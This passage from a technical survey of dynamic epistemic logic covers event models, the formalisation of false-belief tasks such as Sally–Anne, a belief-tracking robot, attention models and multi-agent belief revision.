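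This happens in every model, because p is true at every world that remains. The following formula is therefore valid:

[(p ∧ ¬K_b p)!]¬(p ∧ ¬K_b p)

Bob has learned that the sentence was true when Anne said it. The language cannot express this because it has no operator for the past.

A formula φ is *successful* if [φ!]φ is valid. Formulas built from atoms and negated atoms with "and", "or", knowledge and common knowledge are successful, because deleting worlds can only add to what agents know. Formulas that express ignorance may not be. In S5, p and ¬K_b p are each successful, but their conjunction is not. A modeller therefore has to compute the new model to check whether a truthful public statement has become common knowledge.

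The same sentence raises a problem for the thesis that every truth can be known. Suppose p is true and Bob does not know it, so p ∧ ¬K_b p is true. If Bob could know this conjunction, he would know p, and he would also know that he did not know p. Since whatever he knows is true, he would both know p and not know it, which is a contradiction. This argument is Fitch's paradox. One response is to read "knowable" as "known after some announcement". Bob can then always come to know *whether* an atom p is true, since someone can announce p or ¬p. But some truths about his present ignorance stop being true once he learns about them.

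### Event models and product update

Public announcements give everyone the same information. When Anne looks at the coin and Bob only watches her, no single announcement describes this event, because she sees the coin and he doesn't. In 1998, Baltag, Moss and Solecki proposed describing an event in the same way as a situation, with a set of possibilities and links between them for each agent.

An event model U = (E, R, pre, post) has four parts:

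- E is a non-empty finite set of events.
- R gives each agent a an accessibility relation on events. The pair (e, f) belongs to R_a when agent a, if e happens, considers it possible that f is happening.
- pre gives each event a *precondition*, a formula that must be true for the event to happen.
- post gives each event a *postcondition*, which states which atoms the event makes true or false. It leaves all other atoms unchanged.

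The 1998 paper left out postconditions to keep the system simple but noted they were easy to add. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, includes them in the form given here.

The product update of an epistemic model M with U is a new model, M ⊗ U:

- Its worlds are the pairs (w, e) such that pre(e) is true at w.
- Agent a has a link from (w, e) to (v, f) exactly when a has a link from w to v in M and a link from e to f in U.
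- An atom is true at (w, e) if post(e) makes it true, or if post(e) does not mention it and it was true at w.

If the actual world was w and the event was e, the actual world is now (w, e). The formula [U, e]ψ is true at w if pre(e) is false there or ψ is true at (w, e). A public announcement of φ is an event model with one event, which has φ as its precondition and a loop for every agent. Updating with this model deletes the worlds where φ is false, as before.

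The rule for links treats an agent's uncertainty about the event as independent of their uncertainty about the world, except where a precondition connects the two. It also gives agents perfect recall. If Bob could tell two worlds apart before an event, he can still tell apart the worlds that result from them, so product update cannot represent forgetting.

As an example of a postcondition, suppose Anne turns the coin over in front of Bob without either of them seeing which side is up. We need two events, one with precondition h and postcondition ¬h, and the other with precondition ¬h and postcondition h. Neither player can tell the two events apart. The update swaps heads and tails, and both players remain equally ignorant. Bolander notes that DEL is usually defined more generally, so that a postcondition can set an atom to the earlier truth value of any formula. A single event could then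 set h to the old value of ¬h.

### Looking openly and looking in secret

Return to the coin before anyone has looked, when neither player can tell w, the actual world, from v.

Suppose first that Anne looks while Bob watches her from across the table. The event model has two events, see-heads with precondition h and see-tails with precondition ¬h. Anne can tell them apart, but Bob can't. Of the four world-event pairs, the preconditions allow only (w, see-heads) and (v, see-tails). Bob has a link between these two pairs because he could distinguish neither the worlds nor the events, while Anne has no such link. The result is the original two-world coin model, in which Bob knows only that Anne knows which side is up.

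Now suppose Anne looks in secret, and it does not occur to Bob that she might. We use see-heads again, together with an event called skip, in which nothing happens. The precondition of skip is always true. If see-heads happens, Anne knows that it does, but Bob considers only skip possible. If skip happens, both players consider only skip possible. The update gives three worlds:

| World | Coin | Anne's links lead to | Bob's links lead to |
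|---|---|---|---|
| (w, see-heads), actual | heads | (w, see-heads) | (w, skip), (v, skip) |
| (w, skip) | heads | (w, skip), (v, skip) | (w, skip), (v, skip) |
| (v, skip) | tails | (w, skip), (v, skip) | (w, skip), (v, skip) |

At the actual world, Anne knows that the coin lies heads up. At both worlds Bob considers possible, she has no idea. So he wrongly believes that she does not know which side is up:

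B_b(¬B_a h ∧ ¬B_a ¬h)

Anne knows that he believes this. Bob has no false belief about the coin itself, on which he still has no opinion.

The actual world is not accessible to Bob from itself, so his links satisfy KD45 but not S5. An update can produce a false belief like his even when nobody was mistaken before it. If all the links in both the epistemic model and the event model satisfy S5, so do the links in the new model. When the event is secret, the event model does not meet this condition, because Bob considers only skip possible when something else is happening.

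There is also a reduction axiom for event models:

[U, e]K_a ψ ↔ (pre(e) → the conjunction of K_a[U, f]ψ for every event f accessible to a from e)

It works for belief as well. After see-heads, the only event Bob considers possible is skip, which changes nothing. So for any ψ, [U, see-heads]B_b ψ is equivalent to h → B_b ψ. In the actual world, Bob believes after the look exactly what he believed before it, which is why he is now wrong about Anne. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Communication Actions* (Benevides and Lima, 2019) states the general result that, without common knowledge, we can rewrite every formula with event models as one in ordinary epistemic logic. Baltag, Moss and Solecki prove that, with common knowledge, even private announcements to one agent can express things that public announcements can't.

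### What the modeller has to supply

For each event, the modeller must decide what else the agents might think is happening. Each alternative needs its own precondition, postcondition and links. The links must cover events that did not happen, because an agent may believe that they did, or believe that another agent believes so.

Small changes to the story can require a different event model. If Bob suspects that Anne may have looked, the model needs three events, see-heads, see-tails and skip, which Bob cannot tell apart. The update then gives the four-world model in which he returns to the room and wonders whether she peeked. The secret look needs the same four worlds if we want to represent what Bob *knows* as well as what he believes. He has no information that rules out Anne having looked and seen tails, even though the possibility has not occurred to him.

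An event model does not have to include what agents already know about the facts. If Bob already knew that the coin lay heads up, we could still use the event model for an open look, even though it includes see-tails among the events he cannot rule out. See-tails can happen only in a world he has already excluded, so the update gives him no link to it. The modeller can therefore reuse the same event model in different situations.

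Getting that description right can be difficult. Baltag, Moss and Solecki consider a scene where Carol, one of the muddy children, wakes from a doze to what looks like the middle of a joint confession by Anne and Bob. They can see that she suspects something. The model needs events for what Anne and Bob really told each other and for the possibility that they said nothing. It also needs events for statements they didn't make, which are easy to overlook. In some worlds that Carol has to reason about, one of them would have known whether he or she was muddy and would have said something different. The paper's formalization was the last of several attempts.

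Intuition can also mislead in this scene. It is not common knowledge afterwards that Carol suspects Anne of knowing that she, Anne, is muddy, although one would expect it to be. As far as Carol knows, all three children may be muddy. If they were, Anne would consider it possible that she herself was clean, and in that case Carol would see Anne's clean forehead and would not suspect her of knowing that she was muddy.

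Bolander calls the design of event models for partly observed actions "far from a trivial matter". In one example, a father phones a post office to ask whether a parcel is there. Some people may not notice the call, while others stand beside him and hear the question but not the answer. The modeller has to give each group its own links. Later work generates these links from a description of who can observe what.

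Even a correct event model can make the epistemic model much larger. If M has m worlds and U has k events, the product has up to m × k worlds, depending on how many pairs the preconditions remove. Suppose Anne, Bob and Carol each hold one of three cards, so there are six possible deals. Anne shows her card to Bob, and Carol sees this but cannot see which card it is. There are three events, one for each card, and so 18 pairs of a deal and an event. Each deal allows only one of the events, which leaves six worlds. If Anne instead whispers to Bob the name of a card she does *not* hold, each deal allows two events, and 12 worlds remain.

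In another of Baltag, Moss and Solecki's scenarios, Carol pretends to be asleep, and Anne and Bob believe she is. She thinks she hears them whispering that they don't know whether they are muddy. The event model has four events, because Anne and Bob may or may not be whispering and Carol may be listening or asleep. Neither whispering event can happen at the two worlds where Anne or Bob would know, so this one update increases the model from seven worlds to 5 + 5 + 7 + 7 = 24.

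The number of worlds can grow exponentially over a sequence of events. Ten updates with two events each can turn two worlds into 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 if the preconditions remove none. Bolander therefore recommends reducing the model along the way by merging bisimilar worlds. This helps most when many worlds differ only in their history. If Anne and Bob openly toss a second coin and no atom records how it lands, the update doubles the number of worlds, but we can then merge them in pairs. Merging doesn't help with the secret look, because the two heads-up worlds differ in what Anne knows.

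## False beliefs and unobserved events

When Anne secretly looked at the coin, Bob ended up with a false belief because he didn't notice that anything had happened, although nobody had told him anything untrue. DEL can describe such errors and calculate which ones an unobserved event will cause.

An agent a is wrong about φ at a world if this formula is true there:

B_a φ ∧ ¬φ

Here φ can itself be about someone's beliefs. Agent a may credit b with a belief that b doesn't hold, or overlook one that b does hold:

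- B_a B_b φ ∧ ¬B_b φ
- B_a ¬B_b φ ∧ B_b φ

After the secret look, for example, Anne believes h, and Bob believes that she doesn't.

After the secret look, Bob's links from the actual world lead only to the two worlds where Anne hasn't looked, and neither player has a link leading back from those two worlds. So Bob has no link from the actual world to itself, and no chain of links that starts with one of his returns to it.

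In other cases, an agent with a false belief can still reach the actual world through another agent's links. Suppose Bob wrongly believes that the coin lies tails up, but correctly believes that Anne thinks it lies heads up. We again use w (actual, heads up) and v (tails up). From both worlds, Bob's only link leads to v and Anne's only link leads to w. Following Bob's link from w and then Anne's link from v now leads back to w, which Bob regards as the situation Anne mistakenly believes in.

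An agent can also notice an event but mistake it for a different one. Suppose neither player knows whether the coin shows heads or tails, and Anne glances at it and misreads heads as tails. We model this with an event that has precondition h, from which Anne's only link leads to an event with precondition ¬h. After the update, she considers only tails possible. If she had already been certain of heads, the update would have left her with no accessible world.

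### The Sally–Anne task

Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and other mental states to oneself and others. In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced a way to test it in children, the false-belief task. The best-known version is the Sally–Anne task:

1. Sally and Anne are in a room with a basket and a box, and Sally puts her marble in the basket.
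2. Sally leaves the room.
3. Anne moves the marble to the box.
4. Sally comes back.

The experimenter asks the child where Sally believes the marble is. Most children over four answer "in the basket", while younger children usually name the box, where the marble really is.

A child who had missed the move would also say "in the basket", without attributing an error to anyone. Experimenters therefore often ask where the marble is as well, and the child passes only if the two answers differ. A child who passes believes that the marble is not in the basket and that Sally believes it is:

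B_child ¬basket ∧ B_child B_S basket

Bolander formalises the story with three atoms: *basket* and *box* for where the marble is, and *present* for Sally being in the room. The story starts with one world, which both agents consider possible and in which only *present* is true. Each step of the story is an event model, and product update gives the next situation.

| Step | Change to the facts | Worlds afterwards, with their true atoms |
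|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the marble in the basket | *basket* becomes true | One world: present, basket |
| Sally leaves | *present* becomes false | One world: basket |
| Anne moves the marble | *basket* becomes false and *box* true | Actual world: box. Other world: basket |
| Sally comes back | *present* becomes true | Actual world: present, box. Other world: present, basket |

Three of the steps each need only one event, which both agents notice. The step in which Anne moves the marble needs two events, *move* and *skip*, linked in the same way as the events for the secret look. If *move* happens, Anne knows it, but Sally considers only *skip* possible.

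Neither event has a precondition that could fail, so the update combines the single world with both events and produces two worlds. From the actual world, Anne's link leads back to the same world, and Sally's leads to the other one. Both agents' links from that other world lead back to it. The last step makes *present* true at both worlds and leaves the links unchanged.

At the actual world, the marble is in the box and Anne believes that it is, but Sally believes that it is in the basket (B_S basket). Anne knows about Sally's mistake, so B_A B_S basket is also true. So is B_S B_A basket, because Sally thinks that Anne shares her belief. A program that computes this model can answer the experimenter's question correctly.

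### What happens if Sally stays

Bolander then tried a shorter story in which Sally never leaves the room. She puts the marble in the basket, and Anne moves it to the box in front of her. Applying the same two event models to the same starting model gives the same final model as in the longer story, because Sally's leaving and returning only made *present* false and then true again. So the formalisation still implies that Sally believes the marble is in the basket, although she has just watched Anne move it.

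The error is in the event model for the move, which includes the assumption that Sally doesn't notice. In the story, the event is only that Anne moves the marble. Whether Sally notices depends on where she is, which is a fact about the situation rather than the move.

If we wrote a second event model for the case where Sally is watching, someone would have to choose between the two models for each story. To choose correctly, they would already need to know whether Sally notices, which is most of what the task is supposed to test. Bolander therefore requires a formalisation to be *faithful*, which means that each step of the story corresponds to a formal action that we can find without ingenuity or added information. He also wants it to be *robust*, so that it works for many tasks and does not limit how deeply beliefs are nested.

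In *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL*, Gattinger (2019) translates Bolander's first version into propositional formulas, so that a program can check what Sally believes without listing the worlds. Gattinger calls that first version "naive" and leaves the improved one for future work. The translation has the same flaw, because the formula for the move still includes the assumption that Sally does not see it.

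### Making observation depend on the situation

Bolander solves this by attaching conditions to the links in an event model. In an *edge-conditioned event model*, each agent's link from one event to another has a formula. After the update, agent i has a link from (w, e) to (v, f) exactly when i had a link from w to v and the formula on i's link from e to f is true at w. An ordinary event model is the special case where every formula is either always true or always false.

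In the marble example, Sally's link from *move* to itself has the condition *present*, and her link from *move* to *skip* has the condition ¬*present*. The same event model now works for both stories. If she is in the room, she notices the move, and otherwise she thinks nothing has happened.

The atom *present* suits only this story, so Bolander replaces it with *observability atoms*. For any agents i and j, the atom sees(i, j) means that i observes whatever j does. He assumes that all agents observe their own actions. Two general kinds of action are then enough for the whole task:

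- do(i, φ): agent i makes φ true. Everyone who sees i notices, and everyone else thinks nothing has happened.
- oc(φ): the observability atoms change as φ states. The agents who start or stop observing someone notice this, and everyone else thinks nothing has happened.

In the initial model, Sally and Anne see each other. The story becomes:

1. do(S, basket)
2. oc(¬sees(S, A) ∧ ¬sees(A, S))
3. do(A, ¬basket ∧ box)
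4. oc(sees(S, A) ∧ sees(A, S))

After all four actions, Sally believes the marble is in the basket. If we leave out the second and fourth, she believes it is in the box.

Bolander acknowledges that oc could be defined so that anyone who sees Anne also notices when she starts or stops watching another person. But people don't always notice this, even in someone they are paying attention to. In his example, a wife sees everything her husband does, but not necessarily the moment he stops paying attention to her. The choice makes no difference to the tasks he formalises.

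### A false belief about a belief

The same actions can produce a false belief about someone else's belief. In the *chocolate task*, John puts a chocolate bar in a drawer while Mary is in the room. He leaves, then watches through the window without Mary seeing him as she moves the chocolate to a box. Mary falsely believes that John believes the chocolate is still in the drawer.

Just before the move, the model has two worlds, w and v, and the chocolate is in the drawer at both. John sees Mary at w, the actual world, but not at v, the only world Mary considers possible. John knows he is watching, so his link from w leads back to w. At v, both agents' links lead back to v.

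Now we apply do(Mary, ¬drawer ∧ box). Mary notices her own action at both worlds. John's link depends on whether he sees her, so he notices the move at w but not at v. Three worlds matter afterwards:

| World | Chocolate | John's link leads to | Mary's link leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w, move), actual | box | (w, move) | (v, move) |
| (v, move) | box | (v, skip) | (v, move) |
| (v, skip) | drawer | (v, skip) | (v, skip) |

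John and Mary both correctly believe that the chocolate is in the box. But a link for Mary followed by a link for John leads from the actual world to (v, skip), so B_M B_J drawer is true, which means that Mary wrongly believes that John believes the chocolate is in the drawer. John knows that she believes this, so it is also true in the model that John believes that Mary believes that he believes the chocolate is in the drawer.

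An event model with only two events could not produce this result without edge conditions. Suppose one event moves the chocolate and the other doesn't. John must notice the move at w, so he needs a link from the first event to itself. Mary must think he missed it, so he also needs a link from the first event to the second. In an ordinary event model, he would have both links at every world where the move happened. At (v, move) he would then be unsure where the chocolate was, and Mary would believe he was unsure rather than wrong. The smallest ordinary event model that works has three events, linked like the three worlds in the table, so the modeller would have to know the answer in advance to write it down.

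Edge conditions can also make event models much smaller. An ordinary event model needs a separate event for each set of agents who might be watching, because only a precondition can distinguish these cases. For n agents, do(i, φ) would need 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 events, or 513 for ten agents, whereas Bolander's version always has two.

In *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)*, Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl (2025) allow a second condition on each link, which must hold at the world the link leads to. They prove that every edge-conditioned event model has an equivalent ordinary one and vice versa, so edge conditions don't let us describe any new kinds of change. But if n agents may or may not be paying attention when a fact is revealed, every equivalent ordinary model needs at least 2ⁿ events, while the edge-conditioned model grows only in proportion to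 n. Rewriting an ordinary model with edge conditions increases its size by at most a constant factor. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) also uses edge conditions, for actions that different agents can observe in different circumstances.

### A formalisation in hybrid logic

These tasks can also be formalised without DEL. Bolander lists six earlier formalisations or working systems, four of which handle beliefs only up to a fixed depth of one or two. One of the other two, Braüner's *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks* (2013), treats the task as a proof about Sally and does not build a model of the situation.

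Hybrid logic adds names for the points at which we evaluate formulas. In Braüner's proof these points are people instead of possible worlds. If a names Sally, @_a φ means that φ is true from Sally's point of view. A rule of the logic lets us adopt her point of view for part of a proof and then return to our own. The child's reasoning goes like this:

1. Adopt Sally's point of view.
2. Before leaving, she sees that the marble is in the basket, so she believes it.
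3. When she returns, she has no belief to the contrary, so she deduces that the marble is still there.
4. She believes what she deduces.
5. Return to the child's point of view and conclude that Sally believes the marble is in the basket.

Step 3 uses what Braüner calls a "principle of inertia", under which a belief persists unless the person has a belief to the contrary. In DEL, *skip* has the same effect because it leaves all of Sally's earlier beliefs in place.

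The proof resembles the way a person might explain the answer. Unlike every epistemic model, it doesn't assume that Sally believes every logical consequence of her beliefs. It doesn't use the marble's real location, which shows that the child doesn't need to know it to answer correctly. Braüner notes about a similar task that, for the same reason, his formalisation doesn't explain why younger children get the answer wrong.

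The proof takes as a premise that Sally has no belief to the contrary when she returns. The child has to infer this from her absence during the move, but neither the move nor her absence appears in the proof. If Sally had stayed, someone would have to notice that the premise was false and remove it. Hybrid logic fails Bolander's test of faithfulness because it has no actions that correspond to the steps of the story. It is better suited to analysing a piece of reasoning once we know what Sally saw, while edge-conditioned event models are more useful for a machine that has to track events as they happen.

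### A robot that tracks beliefs

In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2020), Dissing and Bolander tested the approach on Pepper, a humanoid robot. People stood behind a table and moved coloured cubes in and out of numbered boxes with lids, or left the room and came back. Two depth cameras beside the robot covered the table and the people.

Neural networks recognised faces and body positions, and printed markers identified the cubes and boxes. If a person's hand came close enough to a cube, the system recorded that the person had picked it up. If the cube then disappeared at the opening of a box, the system recorded that the person had put it in that box. A program turned each record into an action and updated an epistemic model.

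The update rule is a simplified form of Bolander's. It makes two copies of every world and changes the facts in one. Agents who notice the action keep their links within the changed copy. Other agents' links from the changed copy lead to the unchanged one. The program then discards any worlds that no chain of links from the actual world can reach.

To answer a spoken question such as "Where does A believe the red cube is?", the robot searches for a box x for which "A believes that the red cube is in x" is true in the model. Questions about what one agent believes about another's beliefs require only another belief operator.

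Fifty people who had not met the robot before took part in 25 trials of the Sally–Anne task, in different settings and lighting. The robot gave the right answer about their false beliefs every time. But in most trials it missed at least one action, and the experimenters asked the participant to repeat it. This usually happened because someone moved a cube too fast, which blurred the marker.

Dissing and Bolander also designed a harder task on paper and then acted it out in front of the robot, without extra programming. Three people, A, B and C, are in the room, and the cube is in box 1.

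1. A leaves.
2. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves.
3. C moves it back to box 1.
4. A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again.

A and B now both believe, correctly, that the cube is in box 2, although B is right only because A happened to undo what C did. But A never saw B move the cube, and knows that B was out of the room when A moved it. So A wrongly believes that B believes the cube is in box 1. B makes the same mistake about A. The robot answered correctly when asked where A believes the cube is, and where A believes that B believes it is. As far as Dissing and Bolander knew, no robot had passed a task of this kind before. Earlier robots stored a separate list of beliefs for each person, which was enough for the Sally–Anne task but didn't include what people believed about one another.

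The trials tested the robot's cameras more than its logic. If the program receives the right sequence of actions, the definitions guarantee the right answer. Dissing and Bolander therefore say that the robot will "provably pass" any false-belief task built from these actions, unless its perception fails. The perfect score depended on people correcting those failures. The robot also treats its own view of the room as complete, so it can represent that Sally missed a move but not that it might have missed one itself.

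The guarantee also assumes that people believe what the model predicts. The robot assumes that everyone in the room saw everything that happened there. It would be wrong about a person who was looking at their phone, forgot where the cube was, or guessed that someone had moved it.

Belief tracking can still make a robot more helpful. If someone tells this robot that they have come for a particular cube, it tells them where to look unless they already believe the cube is in its actual location. It also speaks up if a person reaches for a box that they wrongly believe contains a cube.

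Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, argues that tasks like Sally–Anne are a poor guide to social ability because they make the test-taker an uninvolved observer. In most encounters, he says, what a gesture means depends partly on how the other person responds, so a robot has to take part in the exchange to understand it. He doesn't reject theory of mind, but he expects the range of situations that robots relying on it can handle to plateau. His objection has little force for the marble, since what Sally saw determines what she believes, but more when the robot takes a hand near a box to mean that the person wants a cube from it. The person may have wanted something else, and the epistemic model contains nothing that would help the robot find out.

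### Noticing only part of an event

People in the same room can see different things. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people watched a video and counted how often the players in white passed a basketball. About half of them didn't notice a person in a gorilla costume walk through the group.

*Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* (Belardinelli and Bolander, 2023) models inattention with atoms that represent which facts each agent is paying attention to. In its example, Anne and Bob watch a video that reveals that there are 15 passes (p) and that there is a gorilla (g). Bob has seen the video before and attends to both facts. Anne attends only to p, but believes that she is attending to everything.

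The event model has events for each part of what the video reveals. Two rules determine an agent's links:

- An agent who attends to a fact learns it, and learns that she was attending to it.
- An agent who doesn't attend to a fact learns nothing about it.

When the video reveals p and g, Anne's links therefore lead to events that reveal only p. She learns that there were 15 passes and still has no opinion about a gorilla. She is also wrong about Bob. Nobody could learn g from an event that reveals only p, so she believes that he has no opinion about a gorilla either:

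B_b g ∧ B_a(¬B_b g ∧ ¬B_b ¬g)

Sally mistook the move for nothing, and Anne mistakes a larger event for a smaller one. In both cases, the agent's links lead to an event with less to notice than the one that occurred.

This version leaves Anne without an opinion about the gorilla, but people who miss something often believe it didn't happen. Belardinelli and Bolander therefore add *default values*, which state what an agent assumes about facts she didn't attend to. If Anne's default for g is "false", she comes to believe there was no gorilla, even if she had no opinion before the video. Her inattention then gives her a false belief about the video as well as about Bob.

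Belardinelli and colleagues extended attention from atoms to arbitrary formulas in 2025. They write A_a φ for "a pays attention to φ", where φ can describe what someone believes or attends to. This lets them model an agent, Anne, who listens to what Bob says about p but ignores Carol, by making A_a B_b p true and A_a B_c p false. If Bob and Carol both sincerely say that p, Anne learns only that Bob believes it.

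In the basic version, an agent can attend to any set of formulas, so Anne could attend to "p and q" without attending to "q and p". The modeller can rule this out by adding principles, for example that an agent attends to a conjunction exactly when she attends to both parts. Such principles do not suit every case. A person with limited capacity might be able to attend to either part alone but not to both together.

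The main example in the 2025 paper is a job application. Anne reads a CV that shows a strong publication record and important contributions to diversity. She believes she is attending to all of it, but she takes in only the publications. An AI system that checks for biased reviewing has read the whole CV but doesn't know what Anne attended to. Anne then fills in a report form, where she describes the publications and leaves the diversity field blank. The system concludes that she did not pay attention to that part of the CV.

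The conclusion follows because the model assumes the blank field means that Anne has no belief about the candidate's contributions to diversity. If she had read about them but left the field blank anyway, the system would wrongly flag her for overlooking them. To allow for this, the modeller would have to add events in which she leaves out something she knows.

The attention models also assume that agents correctly perceive whatever they attend to, so Anne can miss the gorilla but can't mistake it for a bear. The models put no limit on how much an agent can attend to at once. With a limit, they would need a ranking of the formulas to determine which ones an agent takes in when an event reveals more than she can attend to.

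## Correcting false beliefs, and lying

At the end of the Sally–Anne story, Sally believes that the marble is in the basket. If someone then tells her truthfully that it is in the box, she should change her mind, but the standard update does not give that result.

The model has two worlds, w (actual, marble in the box) and v (marble in the basket), and Sally's only link from each world leads to v. Announcing *box* deletes v and both of her links. Only w remains, with no link from it, so she believes everything, including that the marble is in the box and that it is in the basket. Van Benthem and Smets (2015) use a model of this shape in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change* to argue that a logic of changing beliefs needs more structure than accessibility links.

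After the announcement, seriality no longer holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can preserve it by allowing only announcements of the form "φ is true, and every agent considers φ possible". But Sally doesn't consider *box* possible, so this restriction keeps her beliefs consistent only by preventing anyone from correcting her.

### Ranking the worlds

A *plausibility model* gives each agent a cell, which is the set of worlds that her information does not rule out, and a ranking of those worlds from most to least plausible, with ties allowed. She knows φ if φ is true at every world in her cell, and she believes φ if it is true at all the most plausible ones. Every non-empty set of worlds in a cell must have most plausible members, so her beliefs are always consistent.

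Sally's cell contains both w, where the marble is in the box, and v, where it is in the basket, and she ranks v as more plausible. She therefore believes that the marble is in the basket, but doesn't know it. When we announce *box* and delete v, the most plausible remaining world is w, so she now believes that the marble is in the box. She can change her mind because the model still contained w, the possibility she had rejected.

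These models keep S5 for knowledge, KD45 for belief and the principle K_a φ → B_a φ, so they give up B_a φ → B_a K_a φ to prevent belief from collapsing into knowledge.

The ranking also determines what Sally would believe if she learned something. The formula B_a^ψ φ, "a believes φ conditional on ψ", is true when φ is true at the most plausible ψ-worlds in a's cell. It gives us a reduction axiom for belief:

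[ψ!]B_a φ ↔ (ψ → B_a^ψ [ψ!]φ)

If φ is about the marble, announcing ψ doesn't change whether φ is true, so Sally believes φ after the announcement if and only if she believed it conditional on ψ beforehand. If φ is about her own beliefs, what she believes after the announcement can differ from what she believed conditional on ψ. For example, conditional on "the marble is in the box and Sally doesn't believe it", she believes that whole sentence, but like Anne's remark about the cello, it becomes false once Sally hears it.

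Baltag and Renne's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) lists axioms for conditional belief with several agents. One states that if agent a would believe a contradiction conditional on φ, then φ is false. A truth can therefore never make an agent believe a contradiction, which is the problem Sally had under the standard update.

### Two ways to revise a ranking

Deleting worlds is appropriate only if the news is certain. If Sally trusts a speaker who could be wrong, we can keep all the worlds and change their order. Two common policies are:

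- *Radical upgrade* with φ moves all the φ-worlds above all the others, and otherwise keeps the old order.
- *Conservative upgrade* with φ moves only the most plausible φ-worlds to the top, and otherwise keeps the old order.

Suppose the marble could be in the basket, in the box or in Anne's pocket, and Bob tells Sally that it isn't in the basket.

| | Most plausible | Next | Least plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
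| Before Bob speaks | basket | box | pocket |
| After radical upgrade | box | pocket | basket |
| After conservative upgrade | box | basket | pocket |

Under both policies, Sally now believes the marble is in the box. She opens the box and finds it empty, which deletes the box world. After radical upgrade she concludes the marble is in Anne's pocket, but after conservative upgrade she goes back to believing it is in the basket. If Bob looked in the basket, the empty box is no reason to doubt him, so radical upgrade gives the better answer. Conservative upgrade suits a listener who trusts Bob only enough to change her current belief.

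True information can also mislead. Suppose the marble is in Anne's pocket. At first Sally correctly believes that it isn't in the box. Bob's remark is also true, but it leads her to believe that the marble *is* in the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a belief *safe* if no true information about the facts would overturn it. A belief is safe if it holds at every world that the agent ranks at least as high as the actual one. Sally's initial belief was not safe, because she ranked the box above the pocket.

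### Revising beliefs about someone else's revision

Anne also hears Bob's remark and has to work out what Sally now believes. Suppose Anne knows that the marble is in her pocket and expects Sally to suspect her as soon as the basket is ruled out. Before Bob spoke, Anne correctly believed that Sally believed *basket*. Afterwards, Anne believes that Sally believes *pocket*, but Sally believes *box*.

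Anne was right about what Sally believed but wrong about what Sally would believe conditional on the marble not being in the basket:

B_A B_S^{¬basket} pocket ∧ B_S^{¬basket} box

To represent this mistake, the model must include worlds that agree on where the marble is but differ in how Sally ranks the alternatives. It therefore has to specify both what each agent believes about the others and how that agent expects them to change their minds.

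### Postulates for several agents

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed general postulates for rational belief revision, now called the AGM postulates. They concern one agent's beliefs about facts. In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added postulates for repeated revision. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, adapt both sets to the ordinary epistemic models that planning programs use, which contain no rankings. They ask what all the agents should believe about the facts after one of them comes to believe φ. These four postulates matter most here:

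- **Success:** the agent believes φ afterwards.
- **Vacuity:** if φ is compatible with her beliefs, she keeps them all and draws the consequences of adding φ.
- **DP2:** if she learns φ and then something that contradicts it, everyone ends up with the same beliefs about the facts as if she had learned only the later claim.
- **Independence:** if a learns φ and b then learns ψ, a still believes φ, unless learning ψ alone would have led to a believing ¬φ.

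Thielscher and Son define three operators. *Full meet* removes the agent's links to ¬φ-worlds if φ is compatible with her beliefs. If φ is incompatible with them, it discards everyone's beliefs about the facts and starts again from φ alone. The *event-model operator* also removes links when φ is compatible, but otherwise it keeps her worlds and changes the facts in them to make φ true. The third, which we can call the *overwriting operator*, changes the facts in both cases, without removing links.

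A simple case shows how the operators differ. Sally has no idea whether Anne moved the marble, but believes that the lid of the box is shut if Anne did and open if she didn't. The table shows what Sally believes about the lid after different pieces of news.

| | Learns "moved" | Then learns "not moved" | Learns only "not moved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full meet | shut | no opinion | open |
| Event-model operator | shut | shut | open |
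| Overwriting operator | no opinion | no opinion | no opinion |
| Radical upgrade of a ranking | shut | open | open |

DP2 requires the last two columns to agree, so full meet and the event-model operator both violate it. The event-model operator deletes the world where the lid is open before Sally needs it. It also violates DP1, under which learning a stronger claim should make an earlier, weaker one redundant.

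Full meet also violates Independence. Suppose Carol learns that it is raining, and Sally then has to change her mind about the marble. Full meet erases Carol's belief about the rain, even though the marble has nothing to do with the rain.

The overwriting operator violates Vacuity, although Thielscher and Son state that it satisfies every postulate. When Sally learns "moved", Vacuity requires her to conclude that the lid is shut, but she doesn't, because overwriting a fact breaks its connection with other facts.

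They also state that the event-model operator satisfies all the AGM postulates, but it has the same weakness when it overwrites. Suppose Sally believes that Anne did not move the marble, and that the lid is shut if and only if the lamp is on. If she learns first that Anne moved the marble and then that the lid is shut, she concludes that the lamp is on. If she learns both at once, the operator overwrites both facts and leaves her with no opinion about the lamp. This violates Subexpansion, which requires her to believe at least as much in the second case as in the first.

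Rankings avoid these problems by storing rejected possibilities, but someone has to supply a ranking for every agent. The postulates also don't cover higher-order beliefs, which Thielscher and Son leave to future work. Under the event-model and overwriting operators, the other agents don't notice the change, so Anne's beliefs about what Sally believes stay the same. This is correct for a secret discovery, but not for an announcement that Anne hears.

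### Giving up a belief without replacing it

Sometimes news should only make an agent less sure. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which Alice believes that she locked her office door, and Bob tells her that it might be open. She should stop believing that it is locked without coming to believe that it is open. Logicians call this *contraction*.

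Event models can also rank their events by plausibility. Under the usual rule for combining such a model with a plausibility model, one world-event pair is more plausible than another if its event is more plausible, or if the events tie and its world was more plausible. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that no event model produces Alice's change of mind under this rule.

For Alice to suspend judgement, the most plausible pairs must include one where the door is locked and one where it is open. Those pairs can tie only if their worlds tied before Bob spoke. Alice ranked *locked* strictly above *open*, so she cannot suspend judgement under this update rule. The limit comes from the rule and not from rankings, since a modeller could still define a separate operation that makes the two worlds tie.

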